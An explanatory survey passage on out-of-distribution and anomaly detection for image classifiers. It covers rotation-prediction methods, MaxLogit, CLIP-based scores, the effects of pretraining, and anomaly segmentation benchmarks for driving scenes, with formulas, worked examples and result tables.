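A classifier learns by telling classes apart, so it has nothing to learn when all the normal images belong to a single class, such as dogs. In *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) solved this by creating artificial classes. They altered every normal image in 72 ways, combining four rotations, nine positions and an optional mirror flip, and trained a network to identify the alteration. Researchers call such tasks self-supervised because the correct answers come from the data instead of human labelers.

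To score a new image, they applied all 72 alterations to it and checked how well the network identified them. A simple version of their score averages the probabilities of the correct answers:

$$n(x) = \frac{1}{72}\sum_{j=1}^{72} p(j \mid T_j(x))$$

Here $T_j(x)$ is the image after alteration $j$, and a high score means a normal image. The paper's main score also accounts for the network's usual outputs on normal images, but performs only slightly better.

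The method reached a mean AUROC of 86.0% when trained on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and tested with the other nine as anomalies, compared with 64.8% for the best earlier method. On photographs of cats and dogs it averaged 88.8%, while no earlier method averaged more than 52.5%. It did worse on varied classes, with an AUROC of only 58.0% when the normal class was the CIFAR-100 group "non-insect invertebrates".

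### Why a poor guess signals an unfamiliar object

Hendrycks and colleagues argue in their 2019 paper on self-supervised learning that predicting rotations requires a model of shape. They give the example of a zebra, which a network may be able to recognise by its stripes. Stripes look much the same upside down, so to tell which way up the animal is, the network has to learn how features such as the head and legs are normally arranged. It has not learned these cues for an unfamiliar object, so its guesses tend to be worse. The rotation predictor in *PANDA* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) was right 94.0% of the time on normal images and 51.6% of the time on anomalies, compared with 25% for random guessing.

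The task only works if the alteration visibly changes normal images. Golan and El-Yaniv showed this by training networks to tell handwritten digits from their mirror images. An 8 looks almost the same in a mirror, so a network trained on 8s had little to learn, and it detected 3s with an AUROC of only 64.6%. A network trained on 3s detected 8s with an AUROC of 95.7%. Replacing the flip with a seven-pixel shift raised the AUROC of the network trained on 8s to 91.9%.

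Cues that normal images share with anomalies also weaken detection. Reiss and colleagues describe a network trained on deer and tested on horses. The network can use a deer's antlers to tell which way is up, but it can also use the sky, which works equally well for horses. When they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, rotation accuracy rose to 61.3% on anomalies and fell slightly to 92.3% on normal images. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.1% to 86.6%. A network that is better at predicting rotations in general can therefore be worse at detecting anomalies.

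### Adding rotation prediction to a classifier

The 2019 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, who were Mazeika, Saurav Kadavath and Dawn Song, applied the idea to ordinary classifiers as well as to single classes. They gave a CIFAR-10 classifier a second output that predicts whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and trained both outputs together:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p(y\mid x) \;-\; \sum_{r} \ln p_{\text{rot}}(r \mid R_r(x))$$

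The first term is the usual loss for the correct class $y$. The second adds up the losses on the four rotated copies $R_r(x)$ of the image. This training needs no outliers.

The anomaly score combines the two outputs:

$$-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r} \ln p_{\text{rot}}(r \mid R_r(x)) \;-\; \text{KL}\big[U \,\Vert\, p(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is large when the network predicts rotations badly. The KL term measures how far the class probabilities are from the uniform distribution $U$, so it is large when the classifier is confident. The paper puts a plus sign before the KL term, which appears to be a mistake, because confidence would then make an image look more anomalous.

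Suppose the network assigns a familiar image's correct rotation a probability of 96% each time, and assigns 91% to one of the ten classes and 1% to each of the others. The rotation part is 0.04 and the KL term is 1.85. For an unfamiliar image, suppose the correct rotation gets 40% each time and the classes are equally likely, so the rotation part is 0.92 and the KL term is 0. Subtracting the KL term gives the familiar image a score of −1.81 and the unfamiliar one 0.92. Adding it gives 1.89 and 0.92, which wrongly ranks the familiar image as more anomalous.

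The table compares this method with MSP from an ordinary classifier. FPR95 is the share of normal images wrongly flagged.

| Test anomalies | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, rotation | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 91.9% | 98.9% | 25.7% | 2.7% |
| Textures | 87.9% | 97.4% | 45.4% | 8.9% |
| Places365 scenes | 87.7% | 92.2% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2% | 90.9% | 45.9% | 44.9% |
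| Mean of all eight test sets | 91.4% | 96.2% | 28.7% | 16.0% |

Rotation prediction helped on every test set, but much less on the anomalies closest to the training data. For CIFAR-100, it barely reduced false alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues say self-supervision greatly improves detection of difficult, near-distribution outliers, but the evidence comes mostly from their one-class tests.

Moon, Kim and Heo (2022), in *Tailoring Self-Supervision for Supervised Learning*, reran the method with a different network and found a larger gain on CIFAR-100, from 83.5% to 89.1%. Training took five times as many image passes as usual because the network had to process the four rotated copies as well as the original. Using the same rotated image for both tasks takes less computation, but it lowered classification accuracy from 95.0% to 93.4%. Moon and colleagues therefore proposed rotating only a patch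 of each image, which leaves most of the picture intact.

Golan and El-Yaniv had already tried a classifier with two outputs, which reached an AUROC of 95.7% on a resized version of Tiny ImageNet, compared with ODIN's 92.1%. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found in *CSI* that faulty resizing had left artefacts in these images, making the test set easier than it seemed. On a corrected version, the AUROC of a rotation and translation method trained without class labels fell from 94.2% to 86.7%.

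### The one-class version

For a single normal class, Hendrycks and colleagues combined the four rotations with shifts of −8, 0 or 8 pixels in each direction, which makes 36 versions of each image. They used three separate outputs to predict the rotation, the vertical shift and the horizontal shift. The anomaly score is

$$-\sum_{r,s,t}\Big[p_{\text{rot}}(r\mid x_{rst}) + p_{\text{vert}}(s\mid x_{rst}) + p_{\text{horiz}}(t\mid x_{rst})\Big]$$

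where $x_{rst}$ is the image after rotation $r$ and shifts $s$ and $t$. The printed formula leaves out the minus sign here too, although the paper includes it when describing the simpler score that uses rotations alone.

ImageNet pictures are larger, so the researchers could add a fourth task, predicting whether an image had been resized. They also added self-attention, which helps a network compare distant parts of an image. The table gives mean AUROC.

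| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 30 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Golan and El-Yaniv, as listed in 2019 | 82.3% | not reported |
| Classifier trained with outliers | 87.3% | 56.1% |
| Rotation | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| Rotation and translation | 90.1% | 77.9% |
| Rotation, translation, self-attention and resizing | not reported | 85.7% |
| Rotation and translation with outlier exposure | 95.6% | not reported |

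Combining the method with outlier exposure involved applying the same rotations and shifts to the outliers and training the network to give uncertain predictions for them. This gave by far the best result on CIFAR-10.

The advantage over other methods is smaller than the table suggests. With Golan and El-Yaniv's own CIFAR-10 figure of 86.0%, the improvement is about four points instead of eight. When Tack and colleagues reran the rotation methods with another network, adding translations to rotation raised the result only from 88.4% to 89.8%. Later work most weakened the comparison with outlier training, since Ruff and colleagues got far better results from an ordinary classifier, as described earlier.

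Rotation prediction also made classifiers more robust in other ways. When Hendrycks and colleagues added the task to a standard defence, accuracy on CIFAR-10 images altered to mislead the network rose from 44.8% to 50.4%. Rotation prediction also raised accuracy on images with blur, fog, noise and similar damage from 72.3% to 76.9%. Adding rotated images to the training data without the prediction task lowered this accuracy to 63.7%, so the benefit came from predicting the rotation. When some training labels were wrong, rotation prediction reduced the average error from 27.4% to 21.8%.

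Two of the three conference reviewers of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues asked whether other self-supervised tasks would work too. After the authors replied, one was still unsure why predicting rotations helped. Later work tested several alternatives to rotation.

### Treating rotated images as outliers

CSI uses rotation in contrastive learning, another kind of self-supervised training. Contrastive learning makes two copies of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains a network to give the copies similar features and different images different features. Rotated copies usually make this training less effective, because the network has to treat an upright dog and an upside-down dog as the same thing. Tack and colleagues instead trained the network to treat rotated copies as different images, so that they act as artificial outliers.

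The basic score compares a new image with the training images $x_m$:

$$\max_m\ \cos\big(z(x_m), z(x)\big)\cdot \lVert z(x)\rVert$$

$z(x)$ is the feature vector for image $x$. The score is high when $z(x)$ has a large norm and points in nearly the same direction as the feature vector of some training image. CSI sums this score over the four rotations and combines the total with the output of a rotation predictor.

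On one-class CIFAR-10, ordinary contrastive learning had an AUROC of 87.9%. Adding rotated copies as matching images lowered this to 76.5%, while CSI reached 94.3%. On the 30 ImageNet classes, CSI scored 91.6%, compared with 85.7% for the 2019 method. The improvement was largest on some of the hardest tests, such as detecting scenes from Places365 with all 30 ImageNet classes as unlabelled normal data. CSI had an AUROC of 78.3% on this test, and a rotation and translation method had 53.1%, which is close to guessing.

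Tack and colleagues also suggest a way to choose the alteration using only normal data. They train an ordinary contrastive network, then measure how easily it separates altered images from the originals. On CIFAR-10, rotation was easiest to detect and worked best in CSI. Shuffling the parts of an image came second on both measures.

### Objects with no upright position, and small defects

Rotation is a poor choice when normal images have no natural upright position. A photograph of gravel looks equally plausible at any angle, so a network cannot learn the correct rotation from it. When Tack and colleagues used textures as the normal data and textiles as the anomalies, CSI with rotation did worse than ordinary contrastive learning. Adding Gaussian noise to the images worked better.

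Small defects cause a different problem. A scratched bottle is still recognisably upright, and a network can predict its rotation without using the scratched area. Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *CutPaste*, designed a task for such defects:

1. They cut a small rectangle from a normal image, sometimes rotating it or changing its colours, and paste it at a random place in the same image.
2. They train a network to distinguish untouched images, images with a pasted rectangle and images with a long, thin pasted "scar".
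3. They discard the network's final output and measure how far the features $f(x)$ of a new image are from those of normal images.

The last step uses the squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$(f(x)-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the normal features and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together. A difference counts for more in a direction where normal images vary little.

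The table gives AUROC on MVTec-AD, the set of factory photographs.

| Normal images | Rotation prediction | Cut and paste |
|---|---|---|
| Toothbrushes | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| Screws | 35.8% | 86.3% |
| Carpet | 29.7% | 93.1% |
| Mean of all 15 categories | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Rotation prediction works well on the toothbrushes, which all lie in the same position, but does worse than guessing on the screws, which lie at different angles. On one-class CIFAR-10, where the anomalies are whole objects, the order reverses and rotation prediction does better than cutting and pasting. Li and colleagues report 91.3% for rotation and 69.4% for cutting and pasting.

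The pasted patches do not have to look like real defects. When Li and colleagues plotted the network's features, the artificial defects hardly overlapped with the real ones, yet the network separated both from normal images. The researchers suggest that the task trains the network to detect breaks in a regular pattern. An easier version, which covered a rectangle with plain grey, reached only 71.3%, probably because the network could detect the grey without learning much about the object.

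The choice of task therefore depends on the kind of anomaly, which an operator may not know in advance. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) argues that even the settings of an alteration, such as its strength, can determine whether detection succeeds. It addresses this by using an unlabelled collection of both normal images and anomalies. The operator doesn't have to label the images but must already have collected some anomalies.

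### Pretrained features

All these methods learn their features from the normal images alone, which is difficult when there are few normal images. Reiss and colleagues tried a much simpler detector that uses a network already trained to classify ImageNet. Without further training, it scores each new image by its average distance to the nearest normal images in feature space. The table compares this detector's AUROC with that of the 2019 rotation and translation method.

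| Normal data | Rotation and translation | Pretrained features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (20 groups) | 80.1% | 94.1% |
| Aerial photographs | 73.3% | 93.0% |
| Flowers | 65.9% | 94.1% |
| Blood cells | 57.7% | 87.4% |
| Factory items | 65.5% | 86.5% |

The flower classes had only about ten training images each, far too few to learn good features from scratch. The aerial photographs had about 650 per class, so the weak result there may have more to do with the photographs having no natural upright position.

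The pretrained network has a large data advantage in this comparison. Like CLIP, it had probably also trained on the kinds of objects that serve as anomalies in the CIFAR-10 test. This overlap is less likely to explain the results on blood cells and aerial photographs, which look very different from most ImageNet pictures.

Reiss and colleagues then trained the network further to pull the features of normal images towards a common centre. If this training goes on too long, the network maps every image to the same point and can no longer detect anomalies. They prevented this by stopping early or by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for ImageNet. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose to 96.2%, above CSI's 94.3%.

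Pretraining also reduced the benefit of the cut-and-paste task. Li and colleagues found that features from an intermediate layer of an ImageNet network reached 96.8% on the factory photographs without any training on them. Further training with their task raised this to only 97.1%.

### Results in later benchmarks

For classifiers with several classes, Zhang and colleagues compared rotation prediction with MSP on the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. The table gives AUROC.

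| Training data | Near-OOD, MSP | Near-OOD, rotation | Far-OOD, MSP | Far-OOD, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 92.7% | 90.7% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 76.4% | 77.8% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 81.6% | 90.1% | 92.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 76.5% | 85.2% | 90.0% |

Rotation prediction improved far-OOD detection on every dataset but made near-OOD detection worse on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. This may be because an unfamiliar object that resembles the training data often has the same cues about which way is up, as in the deer and horse example. A network trained on many classes may also learn more of these shared cues.

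CSI did worse than rotation prediction in this benchmark, scoring 89.5% on near-OOD and 92.0% on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it scored below MSP on both, and its classification accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 77.3% for the ordinary classifier. Tack and colleagues had reported that CSI improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the benchmark's training settings may not have suited it. Zhang and colleagues lacked the computing power to run it on ImageNet.

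*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) points out that rankings also changed between datasets in the first version of OpenOOD. Most new detectors for classifiers in 2025 and 2026 start from a network trained in the usual way and change only the anomaly score. Self-supervised training is now more common at an earlier stage, in building large general-purpose networks such as DINOv2, which supplied the image features for the likelihood tests described earlier.

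## Do the methods still work with thousands of classes and large pretrained models?

The simplest way to change the anomaly score is to leave out the softmax. In the *Scaling* paper, which appeared in 2019 and in expanded form in 2022, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using the largest logit itself:

$$\text{MaxLogit}(x) = \max_i z_i$$

MaxLogit uses the negative of a classifier's largest logit as the anomaly score, so an input looks unfamiliar when no class gets strong support. "Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings" proposed it because the maximum softmax probability (MSP) gets worse at detecting anomalies when a classifier has many similar classes. CIFAR-10 has one class for dogs, while ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds, so softmax can split the probability for an ordinary dog photo among several breeds and make the photo look anomalous.

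### Why similar classes mislead MSP

Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes receives a photograph of a dog that could be any of three breeds. It computes a logit of 10 for each of those breeds and 0 for every other class. It then receives a photograph of an unfamiliar object that slightly resembles one known class, and computes a logit of 8 for that class and 0 for the rest.

| Photograph | MSP | Largest logit |
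|---|---|---|
| Familiar dog, three possible breeds | 0.33 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar object | 0.75 | 8 |

MSP makes the dog look more anomalous than the unknown object, while MaxLogit ranks the two correctly. If the classifier had one class for all three breeds, with a logit of 10, the dog's MSP would be 0.96. The dog's MSP is therefore low because the labels divide dogs so finely, not because the dog is unfamiliar.

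The two scores are related by

$$\ln \text{MSP}(x) = \max_i z_i - \ln \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

The last term is 11.1 for the dog and 8.3 for the object. It grows when several classes have high logits, so an image that fits more than one class gets a lower MSP.

MaxLogit also uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The cat and the teapot in the first example both had an MSP of 84%, but the cat's largest logit was 4 and the teapot's was 1. Ordinary training doesn't directly control this level, because its loss depends only on the probabilities. MaxLogit works when unfamiliar inputs happen to produce lower logits, as they tend to when their features are weak.

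### Results on ImageNet and Places365

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the score on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with noise, textures, scenes and computer-generated blobs as outliers. The table gives mean AUROC and includes DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch.

| Training data | MSP | Confidence branch | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.6% | 76.9% | 87.2% |
| Places365 | 76.0% | 31.1% | 85.8% |

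The difference on CIFAR-10 was negligible (90.08% for MSP and 90.22% for MaxLogit), so MaxLogit's advantage had not shown up on small benchmarks. But more than half of the ten-point gain on Places365 came from the artificial blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. AUROC rose only from 61% to 64% on scenes of 69 other types, which were the hardest and most realistic test.

To check their explanation, they built a second detector that allows for similar classes in another way. For each class $k$, it averages the probabilities that the network gives to validation images it assigns to that class. The average, $d_k$, serves as a template, and the anomaly score is the distance to the closest one:

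$$\min_k \text{KL}\big[p(y\mid x)\,\Vert\, d_k\big]$$

A template for a dog breed already spreads some probability over similar breeds, so an ambiguous dog can still match it. The detector that uses these templates had an AUROC of 88.7% on ImageNet and 85.8% on Places365, about the same as MaxLogit's, which supports the explanation.

But MaxLogit is not reliably better for other networks. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, compared 525 ImageNet classifiers. They took outliers from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, after removing the classes that ImageNet covers. For each network, they sorted the unknown classes by its average confidence on them and built 11 tests of increasing difficulty.

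Replacing MSP with MaxLogit made detection worse for most of the networks but better for some vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The best result in the comparison came from a large vision transformer with MaxLogit. An operator would therefore have to test both scores on the network in use.

### Pictures with several labels

Many photographs contain more than one known object, such as a person riding a bicycle. A multi-label classifier computes a separate probability for each class with the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z_i})$, so the probabilities need not sum to one. If three known objects each have a logit of 6 and all other logits are very low, each object gets a probability of 99.8%. Applying a softmax to the same logits gives each object only 33%, so MSP would rate an image as more anomalous when it contains several known objects.

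Hendrycks and colleagues trained such classifiers on PASCAL VOC and COCO, two datasets of everyday scenes, and used 20 other classes as outliers, including dolphins, croissants and bamboo. The local outlier factor in the table is an older method that compares the density of features around an input with the density around its neighbours.

| Training data | Local outlier factor | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
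| PASCAL VOC | 68.4% | 74.2% | 90.9% |
| COCO | 70.2% | 70.7% | 90.3% |

The large gain over MSP partly reflects a weak baseline, since softmax does not suit multi-label classifiers. The natural baseline is the largest sigmoid probability, which ranks images exactly as MaxLogit does because the sigmoid always rises with the logit. The test does show that this ranking works well. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, reports that almost all earlier robustness techniques failed to carry over to multi-label data.

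### Pretraining and the near-perfect results of 2021

Starting from a network already trained on a larger dataset can also improve detection. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) trained networks on a low-resolution version of ImageNet, then briefly on the target dataset, and kept MSP as the detector.

| Target data | AUROC from scratch | AUROC with pretraining |
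|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.4% | 83.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 71.8% | 73.9% |

Pretraining also at least halved the calibration error on all three datasets. The pretraining data for Tiny ImageNet excluded its 200 classes, and detection improved much less there than on CIFAR-100. Overlap between the pretraining classes and CIFAR-100's may explain some of the difference. In the paper's separate experiments on wrong labels and adversarial inputs, though, removing 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pretraining data had little effect.

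Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, got much better results with newer networks. They pretrained the networks on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution test set. They scored images by MSP and by Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class average. The best earlier AUROC on this pair of datasets was about 85%.

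| Pretrained network | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| Larger ResNet | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| Vision transformer | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| Vision transformer with ResNet layers | 92.1% | 96.2% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.2% | 95.3% |

MLP-Mixer also divides an image into patches but combines them more simply. The researchers tried the task themselves and estimated human performance at 96%, roughly the same as the best network. Training a final layer with one example image of each unknown class raised AUROC to 98.7%, and using ten of each raised it to 99.5%. These examples came from the same unknown classes used in the test, which the original outlier exposure experiments did not allow.

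### The overlap objection and the Species dataset

According to the *Scaling* paper, more than 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes overlap with CIFAR-10, so the pretrained networks had learned to recognise many of the animals and vehicles that the test treated as unknown. Hendrycks and colleagues called this kind of test invalid in their 2022 conference slides.

Whether this objection matters depends on what counts as "unfamiliar." If an operator only wants to reject objects outside a fixed list, pretraining the network on some of those objects can help. But the CIFAR test doesn't measure whether the network would detect something that was also absent from its pretraining data, such as a newly discovered species.

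Fort and colleagues also found that a vision transformer pretrained without labels reached 88.8%, compared with 93.1% for one pretrained with labels and stopped early so that its classification accuracy was similar. Learning the names of the overlapping classes may account for part of that gap, but the model pretrained without labels still beat the earlier record.

The second result comes from DNA sequences. The classifier was trained on ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the outliers were 60 classes discovered after 2016. A method that included pretraining on data without the test classes raised AUROC from 64.8% to 77.5%. Pretraining can therefore probably help even when its data doesn't include the test classes, although the researchers also changed the type of network.

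Hendrycks and colleagues built the Species dataset to test large pretrained networks on unknown classes. They collected photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, and kept only species absent from ImageNet-21K. Software and paid workers removed poor or irrelevant pictures, leaving 714,379 images in 1,316 classes, from mammals to fungi. The researchers tested classifiers trained on ImageNet-21K, with ImageNet-21K pictures as the normal data.

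| Network | Mean AUROC, MSP | Mean AUROC, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 54.6% | 63.2% |
| Vision transformer | 53.7% | 61.9% |
| MLP-Mixer | 54.7% | 62.5% |

The three types of network performed almost identically. MSP was barely better than guessing on average, and it did worse than guessing on six of the ten groups with every network. MaxLogit improved the average by about eight points but was still poor. It detected microorganisms with an AUROC of 81 to 85% and mammals with only 46 to 50%.

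These results show that large-scale pretraining and vision transformers do not solve detection in general. It is still unclear how much of Fort and colleagues' success came from overlap, because the tests also differ in other ways. The Species test has thousands of known classes instead of 100, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not use the Mahalanobis distance, the score that worked best for Fort and colleagues. ImageNet-21K also has broad classes such as "bear", so a confident prediction for a species absent from training may be correct.

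Galil and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K improved detection, but their outliers came from the same collection, so the objection about overlap between pretraining data and outliers applies here too. Classification accuracy was the best single predictor of detection performance, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, the correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43.

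### Test images chosen to be difficult

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-O, a harder test for ImageNet classifiers. They started with pictures from a larger version of ImageNet that belonged to none of the usual 1,000 classes, kept those that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those classes, and picked 2,000 clear ones by hand. The dataset includes *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which resembles ImageNet's triceratops class.

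The ResNet-50 scored an AUPR of 16.2% on this test, slightly below the 16.7% or so expected from guessing. A ResNet with three times as many layers reached 18.0%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised the ResNet-50's score to 21.9%, although that dataset contains some of the test images. MaxLogit was slightly worse than MSP across more than ten networks.

The selection method makes these scores hard to interpret. Galil and colleagues point out that ImageNet-O contains exactly the images on which a ResNet-50 is overconfident, so it is biased against that network. All the other networks they tested did better on it, and many did well. Most unknown classes were among the hardest for some networks and the easiest for others. One exception was the viceroy butterfly, which every network mistook for the very similar monarch more than half the time.

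Another problem is that some supposed outliers contain known objects. A detector that accepts such an image is correct, but the benchmark counts this as an error. *In or Out?* (2023) found that many detectors score higher than published once these images are removed. Even so, many combinations of detector and classifier failed basic checks. The paper also introduced NINCO, a clean test set, which has 5,879 hand-checked images in 64 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

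### Detection from class names

CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, can also handle many known classes. Fort and colleagues gave it the CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 class names and used the total probability of the CIFAR-10 names as the anomaly score. The AUROC was 94.7%, compared with 69.5% using only the CIFAR-100 names and the softmax confidence. For house numbers, adding the word "number" raised the AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%.

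An operator often does not know what the outliers will be called, so *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) uses only the names of the known classes. Its score, called maximum concept matching, is the largest softmax probability over those names. Softmax helps here, although it hurt in the dog example, because CLIP's similarity scores vary little between pictures and the useful signal is how far the best match stands out from the rest.

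Suppose a dog photograph has a similarity of 0.30 with the class name "dog" and 0.20 with each of nine other class names, while an unfamiliar picture has a similarity of 0.30 with one class name and 0.28 with each of the other nine. The largest similarity is the same for both pictures, but multiplying the similarities by 100 and applying a softmax gives the dog photograph a top probability of over 99.9% and the unfamiliar picture a top probability of 45%.

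In Galil and colleagues' comparison, the best CLIP model outperformed 96% of the other networks, although CLIP did best on the easier tests. An operator can also change CLIP's list of known classes without retraining. But the overlap objection probably applies to CLIP too.

Most CLIP detectors also assume that each picture shows one central object. *GL-MCM* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) adds a score for separate regions of the picture, so that a picture with a known object can count as normal even when it also contains unknown ones. Whether it should count as normal depends on the application.

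### What further scaling has changed

Larger pretrained networks have made simple detectors much better. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, left the networks unchanged and used no class labels. They compared two scores computed from the networks' features. One is the Mahalanobis distance from the average of all the normal data. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and computes

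$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{\kappa(z)}$$

where $s$ is the gradient of the log density and $\kappa$ measures how sharply the density curves. For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, $T$ equals the squared distance from the centre divided by $d$. It is close to 1 for typical samples and 0 at the centre, so it can detect the improbably "normal" inputs that defeat plain density. ReSCOPED flags inputs whose value of $T$ is unusual for normal data.

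With features from DINOv3, a recent image network trained without labels, ReSCOPED detected CIFAR-10 images among CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 94.3%, close to that of Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned networks. DINOv3 was very probably trained on pictures of the same kinds of objects as those in CIFAR-10, so this result does not answer the overlap objection either. With weaker networks, which of the two scores worked better depended on the dataset, but the difference almost disappeared in the largest image and language models tested.

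Fine-tuning no longer always improves out-of-distribution detection. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet made detection worse on three of four outlier sets.

Progress is slower when the outliers are close to ImageNet's own classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compares twelve networks of different sizes on ImageNet-OOD, a hand-checked set of 31,807 images from 637 other classes. It trains a classifier directly on normal images and outliers to estimate how well any detector could do with a network's features. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier had over 5% error because some outliers had the same features as normal images.

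The best of six standard detectors also did much worse than the specially trained classifier at every size. Computing the Mahalanobis distance from only the most informative features closed much of that gap, but choosing those features required examples of the outliers.

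## Can a detector mark an unknown object pixel by pixel in a driving scene?

Most OOD detectors give each image a single score. A self-driving car needs a more detailed output, because a street with a refrigerator lying in it is still mostly an ordinary street, and the car has to locate the refrigerator. Anomaly segmentation therefore gives every pixel its own anomaly score.

Detectors usually start from semantic segmentation, in which a network labels each pixel as road, car, building or another known class. Basart describes this as ordinary classification applied to every pixel. The network computes a full set of logits for each pixel, so MSP and MaxLogit can score each one as they would a whole image. Together, the scores form a map of the image's unfamiliar regions.

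To label a pixel, the network also uses the pixels around it. Galesso, Bravo and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that a network that relies on context may label a large animal in the road as a vehicle, while one that relies on local appearance may label the people on a billboard as pedestrians.

### Boundaries and small objects

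Many false alarms occur where two known classes meet. Suppose a pixel in the middle of the road has a logit of 10 for "road" and 4 for "pavement", which gives an MSP of 99.8%. At the kerb both logits might be 10, so the MSP drops to 50% even though nothing there is unfamiliar, but the largest logit is still 10. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why MaxLogit raises fewer false alarms than MSP along the outlines of objects, though it still raises many.

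Anomalies also tend to be small. They fill 0.83% of the average image in one of the benchmarks below and about 0.1% in another. Pixel counts can therefore hide serious failures. Suppose a set of images contains one unknown object of 9,000 pixels and nine of 100 pixels each. A detector that marks only the large one finds 91% of the anomalous pixels but misses the other nine objects, any of which could cause a crash.

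### The CAOS benchmark

The *Scaling* paper introduced the Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation (CAOS) benchmark, which has two datasets. For the first, StreetHazards, Hendrycks and colleagues modified the driving simulator CARLA and placed three-dimensional models of unknown objects in its streets, so that it drew each object with the same light and weather as its surroundings. They did this because an object pasted into a photograph often has the wrong lighting, an odd orientation or visible edges, and a detector could recognise it by these signs of editing.

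Networks train on 5,125 images from three simulated towns, with 12 known classes. The 1,031 validation images come from a fourth town and contain no anomalies. The 1,500 test images come from two other towns and contain 250 different foreign objects, including kangaroos, pirate ships, washing machines, bassoons and a space shuttle.

The scenes are often unrealistic despite their realistic lighting. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the objects may be the wrong size or appear where they would not normally occur. Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, add that most of the objects are not in places that matter for driving.

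The second dataset, BDD-Anomaly, uses real photographs from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving scenes. Hendrycks and colleagues chose motorcycles, bicycles and trains as the anomalies and moved every image that contained one into the test set. This left 6,280 images for training, 910 for validation and 810 for testing.

They compared MaxLogit with five other scores. "Background" is the probability of the catch-all background class. "Dropout" runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the predictions vary. The autoencoder compresses and rebuilds the image, and its score is the error at each pixel. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged.

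| Score | StreetHazards AUROC | StreetHazards AUPR | StreetHazards FPR95 | BDD-Anomaly AUROC | BDD-Anomaly AUPR | BDD-Anomaly FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.7% | 6.6% | 33.7% | 87.7% | 3.7% | 24.5% |
| Confidence branch | 65.7% | 1.5% | 68.4% | 85.6% | 3.9% | 25.6% |
| Background | 58.6% | 4.5% | 69.0% | 69.7% | 1.1% | 40.1% |
| Dropout | 69.9% | 7.5% | 79.4% | 90.8% | 4.3% | 16.6% |
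| Autoencoder | 66.1% | 2.2% | 91.7% | 64.0% | 0.7% | 74.1% |
| MaxLogit | 89.3% | 10.6% | 26.5% | 92.6% | 5.4% | 14.0% |

MaxLogit is best on every measure, but its AUROC is 92.6% and its AUPR only 5.4%. The two differ so much because anomalous pixels are rare. If anomalies fill 0.83% of an image, about 7,600 of its 921,600 pixels are anomalous. A threshold that catches 95% of them marks about 7,300 correctly, but at a false positive rate of 14% it also marks about 128,000 normal pixels, so only one marked pixel in 19 is anomalous. AUROC hardly reflects this because it compares one anomalous pixel with one normal pixel at a time.

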